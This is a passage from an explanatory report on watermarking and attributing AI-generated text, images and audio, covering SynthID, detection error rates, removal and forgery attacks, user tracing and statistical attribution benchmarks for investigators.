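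SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, belongs to this family. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) call its method tournament sampling in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software combines the key with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) to make a seed. From the seed it computes a score of 0 or 1 for every token for each round of the tournament. It then draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them at random and keeps the higher-scoring token of each pair, breaking ties at random. It pairs the winners again and compares their scores for the next round, repeating this until one token remains, which becomes the next token of the text. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. The researchers generally use 30 rounds, which would mean over a billion candidates if the software drew them all, but a vectorised calculation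 can replace the individual comparisons.

A single round with two equally likely words shows why the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. If the scores are reversed, it wins 25% of the time, and if they are equal, 50%. Over random keys, all combinations of scores are equally likely, so "grey" wins half the time on average, as it would without the watermark. But the winner's score averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a token that the key did not influence. The detector averages the scores over all tokens and rounds, and a long watermarked text averages above 0.5. If the model is certain of the next word, every candidate is the same token and the average stays at 0.5.

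This guarantee holds on average over keys, so with one fixed key, a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. The software must also leave a token unmarked if the few tokens before it have already been used as a seed in that answer, because reusing the seed would repeat the same bias. SynthID-Text has another setting, with more than two competitors per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but alters the probabilities.

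Google tested the quality-preserving setting on live traffic, comparing about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the mark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that users did not mind the mark, although Google ran it itself and published only the totals. The trial did not measure how often the detector finds the mark.

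### How much the detectors catch

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured detection with the open-source version of SynthID-Text. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without the watermark, and set the threshold to give 1% false positives. At 200 tokens the detector identified 39% of the marked texts on both models. At 400 tokens it identified 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. On code, a randomly chosen marked program scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and between 25% and 31% of the programs came out identical with and without the watermark.

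These rates are much lower than the 99.4% from 2023, even at a more lenient threshold. Part of the gap comes from the scheme, which does not shift the word probabilities, and part probably comes from the models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can make them even more certain. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average of the scores, while Google's software includes a trained detector, which may do better.

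At 200 tokens, the likelihood ratio is 39 for a flag (0.39/0.01) and about 0.62 for no flag (0.61/0.99). An investigator who began at even odds would raise the probability that the text came from the model to about 97% after a flag, but lower it only to 38% without one. At 400 tokens the ratio for no flag is still above 0.4, so an unflagged page of prose could still plausibly have come from the model. A score well above the threshold is stronger evidence than a flag alone, so an examiner should ask for the score. Google's released detector also returns a third result, "uncertain", for scores in between.

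Applying such rates to a commercial product is harder. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it has not disclosed the settings. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that even OpenAI suggests it will follow.

### What a mark in Claude's text establishes

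Anthropic's detector can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If a person writes a letter in Spanish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word, though all the ideas are the person's. A positive result may therefore fit an innocent explanation as well as it fits an accusation. If Claude only corrects a letter's grammar, the mark can be only in the few changed words and may be too faint to detect.

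According to Anthropic, the mark does not identify the user, although other schemes can embed an account number. Nemecek and colleagues add that a provider could give each customer a separate key and trace text to a customer by checking which key matches. They say no outside test could reveal whether a provider was doing this.

How to interpret a negative result depends on the model version and settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models as old as Opus 3. But it warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the mark reliably if the user changed sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Text that a model generated before Anthropic added watermark support for it has no mark. Anyone running an open-weight model can usually leave out the watermarking step, unless the mark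 is in the weights.

### Who can run the test

The owner of the key decides who may use the detector. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers who need to check their own output. The list does not include students who dispute a result. Nemecek and colleagues object that a wrongly accused person can challenge the finding only through the tools of the company that produced it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose recalibration after a product's release and signed detector reports, which would at least give both sides a fixed document to discuss.

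Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined what an outsider can detect without the key. He asked Claude to complete sentences ending in a number with one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should push the choice the same way after the same number, however the sentence begins. An established test of this kind detected SynthID-Text on a model he controlled. In ten configurations, it detected nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries a watermark. He showed that this can happen if the watermarking software also counts the prompt as earlier text, because it then leaves a word unmarked when the word follows a passage copied from the prompt, and those are the words the test covers.

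A redesigned test did find an effect. On Fable, the share of one word moved by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit of the number, compared with 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which yet carried the mark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under the plan fixed in advance. By November Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as marked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's figure had risen to 47 points, while Haiku 4.5's had barely changed. An open model with no watermark also shifted by 59 points in the same test. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, and the change in Sonnet 5 supports him, but he concludes that only the provider's detector can settle whether a response carries a mark. He also found similar word preferences in several Claude models, as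 one would expect if they share keys. If they do, a positive result would point to Anthropic but would not distinguish between those models.

Some cryptographic schemes aim to make such outside tests impossible. A watermark is called undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell marked output from unmarked output without the key, even with freely chosen queries. One way to build such a watermark uses a pseudorandom code, which produces strings that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can still recognise after some errors. The model uses one of these strings as the source of randomness when it samples its output. The detector reconstructs an approximate copy of the string from the text and checks whether it decodes.

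Only people with the key can test text for an undetectable watermark, but sharing the key widely also creates risks. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes three: a writer could edit a text until the detector no longer finds the mark, a company could test internal documents it has no authority to test, and a stranger could scan someone's public posts to learn when they rely on AI.

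They propose a detection key that works only for some texts. A classifier gives each output a label, such as its subject area, and the software ties the watermark's randomness to that label. The provider can then issue a key restricted to chosen labels. The area chair of a scientific conference, for example, could test submissions in her own field, while marked text from other fields would look unmarked to her. The scheme doesn't stop her from misusing the key within her field. It also depends on the classifier giving an edited text the same label as the original, which may be hard to guarantee for documents that mix subjects.

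### Rewriting, paraphrase and translation

Editing wears a watermark down gradually. Replacing a token spoils its own score and the scores of the next h tokens, whose lists depended on it. If an editor replaces a share e of the tokens, scattered at random, the share of positions that keep their signal is

(1 − e)^(h+1)

The fall from 80 green tokens to 65 in the worked example removes half the surplus. An editor would have to replace about 29% of the tokens to cause this loss with h = 1, and about 13% with h = 4. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because people tend to change words in clusters, which disrupts fewer positions than scattered changes would. The watermark is also easier to detect after rewriting in a longer text. A text of 2,000 tokens with the same green share starts at z = 15.5, and the same rewriting lowers it to 7.7, still far above what chance would produce.

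Paraphrasing software and translation replace most of the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues, who reviewed the published measurements in September 2026, conclude that paraphrasing with a second model substantially weakens the signal per token and that translation removes the mark. They give no single removal rate, which would mean little because the benchmarks differ in text length, type of attack and false positive rate. They also stress that nobody outside the companies could then run such tests on the deployed detectors. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. After Anthropic's announcement, a GitHub tool advertised as stripping the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

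### Forged marks

Someone who wants to falsely blame a provider for a text can use a large amount of marked output, or many queries to a detector, to learn which tokens the key favours after which others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that reconstructing every green list by querying the detector takes V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, that is 2.5 billion for h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³ for h = 4. These figures overstate the protection, because a forger needs only enough favoured combinations to push a text over the threshold. A longer window makes the pattern harder to learn but, as the formula above shows, makes the mark easier to weaken.

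Dathathri and colleagues list this kind of stealing and spoofing among the limitations of watermarks like SynthID-Text. Google and Anthropic have not disclosed the settings of their deployed watermarks, so success rates from experiments on open models with known settings are only a rough guide to how often forgery would work against Gemini or Claude.

Someone can also misuse a genuine mark without studying its pattern. Suppose they take the marked 200-token passage and replace five scattered words, including a name, so that it libels a real person. With h = 1, the expected z falls only from 4.9 to about 4.7. The detector correctly identifies the text as marked, and the provider is blamed for a statement its model never made. The robustness that protects the mark against removal makes this possible. An examiner should therefore ask the provider which parts of the text carry the signal, although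 no test could single out as few as five changed words.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without noticeably damaging the quality of the output. A weak one only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the key stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme is in use:

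1. The attacker can judge whether a candidate answer is as good a response to the prompt as the original. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality oracle.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from the original to essentially any other good answer. They call the source of the changes a perturbation oracle.

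The attacker changes the text a little, keeps the change if the quality holds up, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting text, and so no longer depends on the watermark key. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all the good answers, so it will almost certainly miss the final text.

In a test on Llama-2-7B, the attack cut the green-list scheme's average z from 6.2 to 1.6, and it similarly defeated two other schemes. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only 0.07 to 0.09 lower than the originals on a scale from −1 to 1. These schemes date from 2023, but the argument does not depend on their details.

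The perturbation assumption is the more questionable one. The experiment shows that z falls, but not that small edits can reach any good answer, which may be harder for a long document whose parts depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption fails when only one answer is correct, but argue that such an answer has no room for a watermark either. They expect the quality assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one.

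The theorem does not change the false positive calculation, so a high z on a long passage remains strong evidence of the mark. Weak watermarks are still possible, and they can catch people who paste text unchanged or edit it lightly, which may be most of the cases an examiner sees. The theorem also allows the final text to differ in meaning from the original, as long as it answers the prompt equally well. That suits a student who needs any good essay, but someone who needs to keep particular claims has to paraphrase, which leaves less freedom to change the marked wording.

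## Testing images, audio and video for a watermark

A watermark in a 200-token passage can influence at most 200 word choices. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and viewers don't notice small changes to them. A watermark in a picture can therefore be much easier to detect than one in text, and it can also carry a message, such as a customer number. But it has to survive heavier alteration, because people crop, resize and screenshot pictures, and platforms compress them.

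### Marking the finished picture

SynthID-Image, Google DeepMind's watermark for pictures, adds the mark after the image model has finished its work. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and returns a nearly identical one, and the decoder gives any picture a score for how likely it is to carry the mark. Engineers train the two together:

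1. The encoder marks a picture, within a limit on how much it may visibly change.
2. Software applies a random edit, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression, to the marked picture and to an unmarked one.
3. The decoder classifies both as marked or unmarked.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors.

With x for the picture, f for the encoder, g for the decoder, τ for the random edit and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer, training looks for the f and g that

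minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)
subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures the visible difference and ε is its upper limit. A higher ε makes the watermark more robust but easier to see, and a longer hidden message makes it less robust.

With the green list for text, the false positive rate follows from the random key. No such formula exists here, because nobody can calculate how a neural network will score an unusual photograph. Gowal and colleagues instead estimate the rate by counting. If k of n unmarked test pictures score at least as high as the suspect one, then

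p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

With n unmarked pictures for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a claim of "one in a million" needs about a million unmarked pictures that resemble the item being tested.

Google chose this design mainly because it works with any image model. One detector can cover many products and versions, and the payload (the hidden message) can distinguish them. Detection also has to take little compute, because Google expects platforms and search engines to check far more pictures than anyone generates. The disadvantage is that marking alters the picture. Google's engineers test whether the change is visible by trying to pick the marked copy from a pair, and they aim to be right only about half the time. Logos, black-and-white photographs and nearly uniform pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues mention leaving nearly uniform pictures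 unmarked, so a missing mark on a plain logo is weaker evidence than a missing mark on a photograph.

### Marking the starting noise

A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A provider can hide a watermark in the starting noise. Tree-Ring, an early design, puts a fixed pattern into the noise, which shows only that the picture is marked. Like the undetectable watermarks for text, the PRC watermark uses a pseudorandom code, which lets it store a string of bits. Each bit might decide, for instance, whether one noise value is positive or negative. About half of ordinary noise values are positive, so the marked noise looks normal to anyone without the key.

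To test an image, the examiner runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks whether the estimate contains the watermark pattern or can be decoded despite its errors.

This method adds no distortion to a finished picture, but running the process backwards requires the model. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, tested PRC only on Stable Diffusion because the other two generators in their study were closed. An outside investigator would have the same problem with any closed model. Gowal and colleagues add that the backward run is slow, that new model versions may need new detectors, and that some of these schemes make a model's pictures less varied, an effect that is very hard to measure. A developer can also train a mark into the decoder of a downloadable model to identify the model itself.

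### Sound and moving pictures

Encoders and decoders can mark audio and video in much the same way. SynthID marks sound by making inaudible changes to the waveform. Software can mark a picture only after the model has generated it, but it can mark audio and video largely while the model is still generating them.

A recording can also be only partly synthetic, for example when one invented sentence is added to a genuine interview. A single result for the whole file would not show this, so the detector has to examine the file in pieces. Google's detector checks the images and the sound of a video separately, according to Webmasto's *Google'ın yapay zeka içerik dedektörü SynthID Detector herkese açıldı* (2026), so a real video with a cloned voice-over should show the mark only in the soundtrack.

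Testing a file in many pieces raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a detector tests an hour of audio in 360 ten-second segments, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the errors were independent, an unmarked recording would have about a 30% chance of at least one flagged segment. An examiner should therefore ask whether the stated error rate applies to a segment or to the whole file. Gowal and colleagues list partly marked content among the unsolved problems. Their detection rates cover only still images, so they don't show whether a mark in a cloned voice would survive a phone call like the New Hampshire robocall.

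### Ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the threshold to give 0.1% false positives on average under the strongest edits. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% at maximum strength. The best of the seven rival systems detected 90.6% and 83.4%. For combinations of edits at maximum strength, SynthID-O detected 98.1% and the best rival 56%.

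Google ran this test and trained SynthID-O to withstand edits from a list it had carefully compiled. The comparison probably favors SynthID-O, because the developers of the rival systems had prepared for other edits. We also learn little from it about the exact version in Google's products.

If the figures are roughly right, a missing mark is much stronger evidence about the origin of a picture than of a text. With detection at 99.72% and false positives at 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is nearly 1,000 for finding the mark and about 0.003 for not finding it. After a negative result, an investigator who began at even odds would put the probability that the provider's model made the picture at about 0.3%, compared with 38% for the 200-token text. This assumes that the provider was marking its pictures at the time and that nobody tried to remove the mark. The false positive rate is still too high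 for mass screening, as it would produce 10,000 false alarms in 10 million unmarked pictures. A deployed detector may well use a stricter threshold.

### From a mark to an account

Jiang and colleagues showed how a watermark can identify the user who generated a picture. When someone registers, the provider assigns them a string of, say, 64 bits, stores it and embeds it in everything they generate. To trace an item, the provider decodes 64 bits from it and counts how many agree with each stored string. If the best match reaches a threshold, the provider attributes the item to the user with that string.

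The decoder returns 64 bits even for a picture with no watermark. Each of these agrees with a given user's string about half the time, like a coin toss. With C(64, k) for the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64, the probability that at least 56 agree is

p = [C(64,56) + C(64,57) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 2.8 in 10 billion. When the provider searches the whole database, the chance of matching somebody is about p times the number of users. The last column of the table assumes that editing has flipped each bit of a genuine mark with a probability of 5%.

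| Matching bits required | Chance match with one given user | With 1 million users | With 100 million users | Genuine marks still matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 64 | 2.8 in 10 billion | 0.03% | 2.8% | 99.6% |
| 58 of 64 | 4.5 in 1 trillion | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 96% |
| 60 of 64 | 3.7 in 100 trillion | 0.000004% | 0.0004% | 78% |

If a provider with 100 million users and a threshold of 56 checked 10,000 unmarked pictures, it would accuse an innocent user about 280 times. If other evidence already pointed to one account and the provider compared a picture only with that user's string, the chance of a false match would be 2.8 in 10 billion. A report of a match should therefore state how many strings the provider searched.

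Longer strings help more than stricter thresholds. SynthID-O carries 136 bits. If a provider used all of them to identify accounts and required the same share of matches (119 of 136), the chance of wrongly blaming any of 100 million users would fall below one in 100 billion. A long string also tolerates damage. After the strongest combinations of edits, SynthID-O's decoder read only 89.5% of the bits correctly, or about 14 errors in 136. An exact lookup would fail, but a search for the closest string would almost certainly still find the right account.

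Shorter strings produce far more false matches. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) compared five older ways of hiding a signed user identifier. Spreading the mark as faint noise across the image, especially in its wavelet components (a breakdown of the image by scale), held up well under blur. These noise-based methods hide one bit in each of 32 segments of the image. Even if all 32 bits had to match, an unmarked picture would match one of 100 million users 2.3% of the time.

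The coin-toss assumption is only approximate, because a decoder can lean towards certain bits. Jiang and colleagues found that some bits did lean in their tests on ordinary photographs. At their default threshold of 90%, or 58 of 64 bits, the table gives a 0.05% chance of a false match among 100 million users. Their own upper bound is 6%, more than a hundred times higher, because they allow each bit to match with a probability of up to 55%. Assigning the strings at random cancels the effect on average, but a user whose string resembles what the decoder usually returns for unmarked pictures still has a higher risk of a false accusation. A provider could reduce that risk by running the decoder on many unmarked pictures and withdrawing any strings that match too often.

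In tests with 100,000 simulated users and unedited pictures, the system traced an average of 99.8% of pictures to the right user, and the rate was above 94% for every user. The pictures were only 128 pixels wide. Accuracy fell sharply when JPEG quality was set below 40, which also made the pictures look noticeably worse. Jiang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that makes each new string as different as possible from the existing ones. With 100,000 users, the two most similar strings agreed on 47 bits, compared with 56 for randomly drawn strings. This makes it much less likely that a damaged watermark will be traced to the wrong user.

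### Deliberate removal

How well a watermark resists removal depends on what the attacker has access to. Jiang and colleagues report that someone who has the decoder can reduce detection and attribution to zero without visibly damaging the picture. An attacker who could only submit pictures to a detector and see the results also evaded it every time in their tests, but visibly degraded the pictures, even after many attempts. These tests used HiDDeN, an academic watermark from 2018, so they are only a rough guide to current products.

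Google says it aims only to make attacks without access to the system's internals too expensive to carry out at scale. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-Image withstands weak "re-generation" attacks, in which another model redraws the picture, but they publish no removal rates for stronger ones. The theorem on strong watermarks suggests that a patient attacker with a good enough model can always remove the watermark.

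Opening a detector to the public also lets attackers check whether their attacks worked. Limiting the number of queries is one defence, and Webmasto, citing Engadget, reports that users of Google's detector must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Several people have claimed to have found ways to remove SynthID watermarks, but Google, which makes SynthID, contends that none of them work, according to the May 2026 news report *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*.

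Even a modest chance that someone removed the watermark makes a negative result much weaker evidence. Suppose one in ten people in the suspect's position would have removed the mark successfully. The likelihood ratio for a missing mark then rises from 0.003 to about 0.1, and an investigator who began at even odds that the picture came from the generator ends at a probability of about 9% instead of 0.3%. A missing mark is therefore much stronger evidence about a picture shared casually than about one from a careful propagandist.

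### Copying a genuine mark onto other content

*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that forgery threatens attribution more than removal does, because it can put the blame on an innocent developer. Making a watermark harder to remove also makes forgery easier, since a mark that survives more changes lets more altered images pass as genuine.

The risk of forgery is greatest when every picture carries the same mark. A dishonest verifier with access to the extraction software can copy that mark into another picture, and someone with enough marked pictures can estimate it. Other attackers alter a picture slightly until the detector wrongly reports a mark. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which a forgery method succeeded against Tree-Ring and two similar designs, whose marks do not depend on the picture's content. When they ran the same method on 1,000 unmarked pictures against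 PRC and two other designs, whose marks do depend on the content, it never succeeded. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one attack, and a different one might do better.

Google trains SynthID-Image so that each mark depends on the picture and should fail when someone transfers it to another picture, although Gowal and colleagues give no figures for how often transferred marks fail. They also suggest that the provider store a perceptual hash of everything it generates and accept a picture as its own only if the mark is present and the hash matches. A forger would have to find a picture that the provider had generated and that resembled the forgery. Storing the hashes costs money, and false matches increase as the database grows, so a provider may keep them only for a limited time.

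MetaSeal uses a digital signature to bind the mark to the content:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The creator or provider signs the description with a private key.
3. Software packs the description and the signature into a QR code.
4. A neural network that can also run in reverse hides the QR code in the picture.

To verify a picture, someone runs the network in reverse, reads the QR code and checks the signature with the public key. Fooling a detector no longer helps a forger, who would need the private key to produce a valid signature. But every bit of the signature must be recovered correctly. The signature alone takes 512 bits, and when Zhou and colleagues trained HiDDeN to carry that many, it recovered only about half of them correctly, no better than guessing. MetaSeal recovered the signature perfectly from unedited pictures, partly because QR codes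 have built-in error correction.

Copying the whole code is harder to rule out. The signature covers the description and not the pixels, so it would remain valid if a forger moved the complete QR code to another picture. Zhou and colleagues tried this by blending the code faintly into a new picture and by training a substitute network to embed it, but neither method produced a readable code. Their defence assumes that the real network's parameters stay secret. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that anyone can verify a picture, because the public would have to rely on a service that runs the network.

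If the parameters leaked, the main protection would be to compare the signed description with the picture, but a description such as "a man standing at a lectern" fits thousands of photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a vague description could be reused. A more detailed one needs a denser QR code, which survived ordinary edits less well in their tests. The identifiers that Guan and colleagues embed have a similar weakness, because the signature covers information about the user but not the picture. A forger who could copy the signature intact would have a valid signature on the wrong image.

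MetaSeal also lacks much of the robustness that makes watermarks useful. It needs a JPEG quality setting above 84, and edits to more than about 10% of the pixels often make the code unreadable. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because damage to the code shows that someone has altered the picture. For an investigator, a valid MetaSeal code would be strong evidence of the source, but a missing or unreadable one in a copy from social media would be almost worthless.

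### Who marks, and who can check

Google has put its SynthID watermark into more than 180 billion images and videos and the equivalent of 240,000 years of audio, according to company figures in International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. Other companies began to adopt it in 2026. OpenAI announced in May that it would use SynthID alongside Content Credentials (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), and it extended the watermark to audio on 31 July. Nvidia uses SynthID for its Cosmos models, InfoQ (2026) reports. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs and the South Korean company Kakao as partners.

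On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID watermark detector for images, video and audio to everyone. Google warns on the detector's website, "This is not a general AI detector," as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*.

| Source of the content | Covered by Google's public detector at launch |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Yes, if the product adds SynthID |
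| Apple | Not yet, announced as coming soon |
| ElevenLabs | Not yet, although it is a partner |
| Tools from Meta and Microsoft | No |
| Open-weight models without SynthID | No |

A voice cloned with ElevenLabs, like the one in the New Hampshire robocall, could therefore test negative even if the file is undegraded. So could a picture ChatGPT generated before OpenAI adopted SynthID. An examiner needs to know which companies take part and when each began marking each type of content.

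A positive result also needs careful wording, because it may not mean that AI generated the whole item. Google's detector reports that media "was made or edited with Google AI", and International Business Times Australia notes that it cannot distinguish an entirely generated picture from a real photograph that someone retouched. Someone can therefore discredit a genuine photograph by making a small AI edit, whether the check relies on a watermark or a signed record. OpenAI similarly says a positive result from its checker is a sign that its tools generated *or exported* the content.

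If a signed record survives, it adds details to the watermark result. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the Content Credentials entry gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation. According to OpenAI, a screenshot loses that entry but may keep the watermark. An examiner with only a screenshot may therefore be able to name the company but still need the original file, or the provider's help, to establish when someone made the picture and from which account.

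## Attributing unmarked text from its statistical patterns

Much of the text that reaches an investigator has no watermark, either because the model never added one or because translation removed it. The text still carries a generator trace, which consists of the model's habits of word choice. Given the same half-finished sentence, two models assign somewhat different probabilities to each possible next word, and the differences add up over a few hundred words. An investigator can look for these differences by computing the text's probability under each candidate model, training a classifier on known outputs, or measuring features of style.

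### The text's probability under each candidate

To compare candidates by probability, the examiner does the following:

1. Feed the text to a candidate model token by token, and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. Average the logarithms of these probabilities.
3. Repeat this for every candidate and pick the one with the highest average.

For candidate k and a text of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the average is

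s_k = (1/n) · [log p_k(y₁) + log p_k(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p_k(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Multiplying the difference between two candidate models' average log-probabilities per token by the number of tokens, n, gives the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. For example, if model A's average is 0.05 higher than model B's over 200 tokens, the log-likelihood ratio is 10, and the likelihood ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in favor of A.

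That would be overwhelming evidence if the probabilities were right, but they seldom are. The examiner rarely knows the prompt, and a model asked to write like a ten-year-old gives different probabilities than it would without that request. Outsiders also cannot run closed models to compute the probabilities themselves. Providers used to return some token probabilities through their programming interfaces, but Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *kNNProxy* that GPT-4's interface no longer does.

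The usual solution is to substitute an open model adjusted to imitate the closed one. Wong and colleagues make this adjustment with text collected from the closed model, storing each stretch of context with the token that followed it. To score a suspect text, their software finds the most similar stored contexts at each position and blends the tokens that followed them into the open model's prediction.

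*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that uses training instead. ATLAS is built on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which stays fixed. For each family of models, such as GPT or Claude, the researchers add a small component trained only to make that family's texts more probable. ATLAS then compares the families token by token and limits how much any one token can contribute, so that a typo or an unusual name cannot decide the result.

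### Classifiers and measurements of style

A classifier can attribute text without using the candidate models' probabilities. The developer collects outputs from each candidate, labels them by source and trains a neural network to predict the label. The network can pick up cues that nobody thought to measure, but some of them may have nothing to do with the model. If most of the news articles in the collection came from one model, the network may learn to attribute news to that model. Careful researchers therefore give every candidate the same prompts.

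With style features, the examiner decides in advance what to measure, as scholars of disputed authorship have done since the nineteenth century. A simple version counts short sequences of words or letters. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, propose a more elaborate one called TRACE:

1. Run a small language model, GPT-2, over the text and note at each position how uncertain it is about the next token.
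2. Pair each of these values with the one after it and plot the pairs as points in a square.
3. Smooth the points into a map of 50 by 50 cells.
4. Compare the map with those of books known to come from each candidate, and name the model whose book has the closest map.

GPT-2 serves here only as a measuring instrument and is not a candidate source. The maps of GPT models tend to look rounder than those of Gemini models, which are closer to square. An examiner can show these maps to a court more easily than the internal workings of a classifier.

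### New subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, MAABench, to measure how well these methods work when conditions change. They gave the same prompts to four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama and kept texts of 90 to 220 words. They trained the methods only on text from the oldest version of each family, covering news, Wikipedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. The test added the three newer versions of each family, as well as patents and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, for which the models were also told to write as a particular persona.

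The table gives the share of texts that ATLAS and the best of nine earlier methods each assigned to the right family. Guessing would get 20%. The last column converts ATLAS's accuracy into a likelihood ratio for the named family against any one of the others, assuming for simplicity that errors spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best earlier method | Likelihood ratio for ATLAS |
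|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% | about 1,400 |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.3% | about 190 |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% | about 21 |
| New subjects and versions | 74.3% | 65.3% | about 12 |

An ATLAS attribution to Claude is thus over a hundred times weaker as evidence in the bottom row than in the top one. An examiner has to know which row a case belongs to. A developer can replace a model within months, so a case with a recent text and an older attribution tool probably belongs in one of the bottom two rows.

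Detecting that a machine wrote the text was much easier. Even with new subjects and new versions, ATLAS scored a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one 99.75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.9975). A tool that detects machine text this well can still name the wrong family for one text in four.

On a second benchmark, OpenTuringBench, ATLAS scored 95.7% on unfamiliar material, while the best rival scored 62.2%. But on one of the benchmark's variations on familiar material, ATLAS scored only 41.9%, and no rival scored above 32.4%.

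Some published accuracy figures come from tests on models that few people still use. Wong and colleagues report that kNNProxy attributed text with an average accuracy of 84%, but they tested it only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama-2-70B, which all date from 2023. Accuracy was 94% for Llama 2 and 88% for PaLM 2, and most mistakes confused Claude with one of those two. The test texts included paraphrased and otherwise altered ones, which makes the result more impressive. But the stored examples came from the same four models as the test texts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on text from a current model or any other model outside the list.

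### Books from a model that is not on the list

Shetty and colleagues generated 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, with ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Each model wrote an outline and then expanded it segment by segment. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book to remove titles and other text that could give away the source model.

They also gave every method a confidence threshold, below which it names no source, so that they could test it with an open candidate set. They left one model out of the training data, then gave the method that model's books, for which the only right answer is "none of these". The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the models. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong attributions.

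| Method | Known genres | New genres | Model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of short sequences | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Neural classifier (BERT-AA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| TRACE (one variant) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

These figures are for methods trained on at least ten books per model. The scores for left-out models varied between the three random splits of the data, by as much as 0.35 for the sequence counts, so the ranking in that column is uncertain, though the size of the drop is not. Methods that are almost always right about known models will often attribute an unknown model's book to one of the known models. The classifiers frequently chose another model from the same family, which may be acceptable for deciding which company's models to investigate, but not for identifying the exact model that wrote the book.

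With only three to five books per model, every method scored lower on both known and new genres. The best TRACE variant reached 0.67 on known genres and 0.49 on new ones. The same variant perfectly separated the generated books from books by ten human authors. The human books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, and present-day human prose may be harder to tell apart from generated text.

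### Models that write like other models

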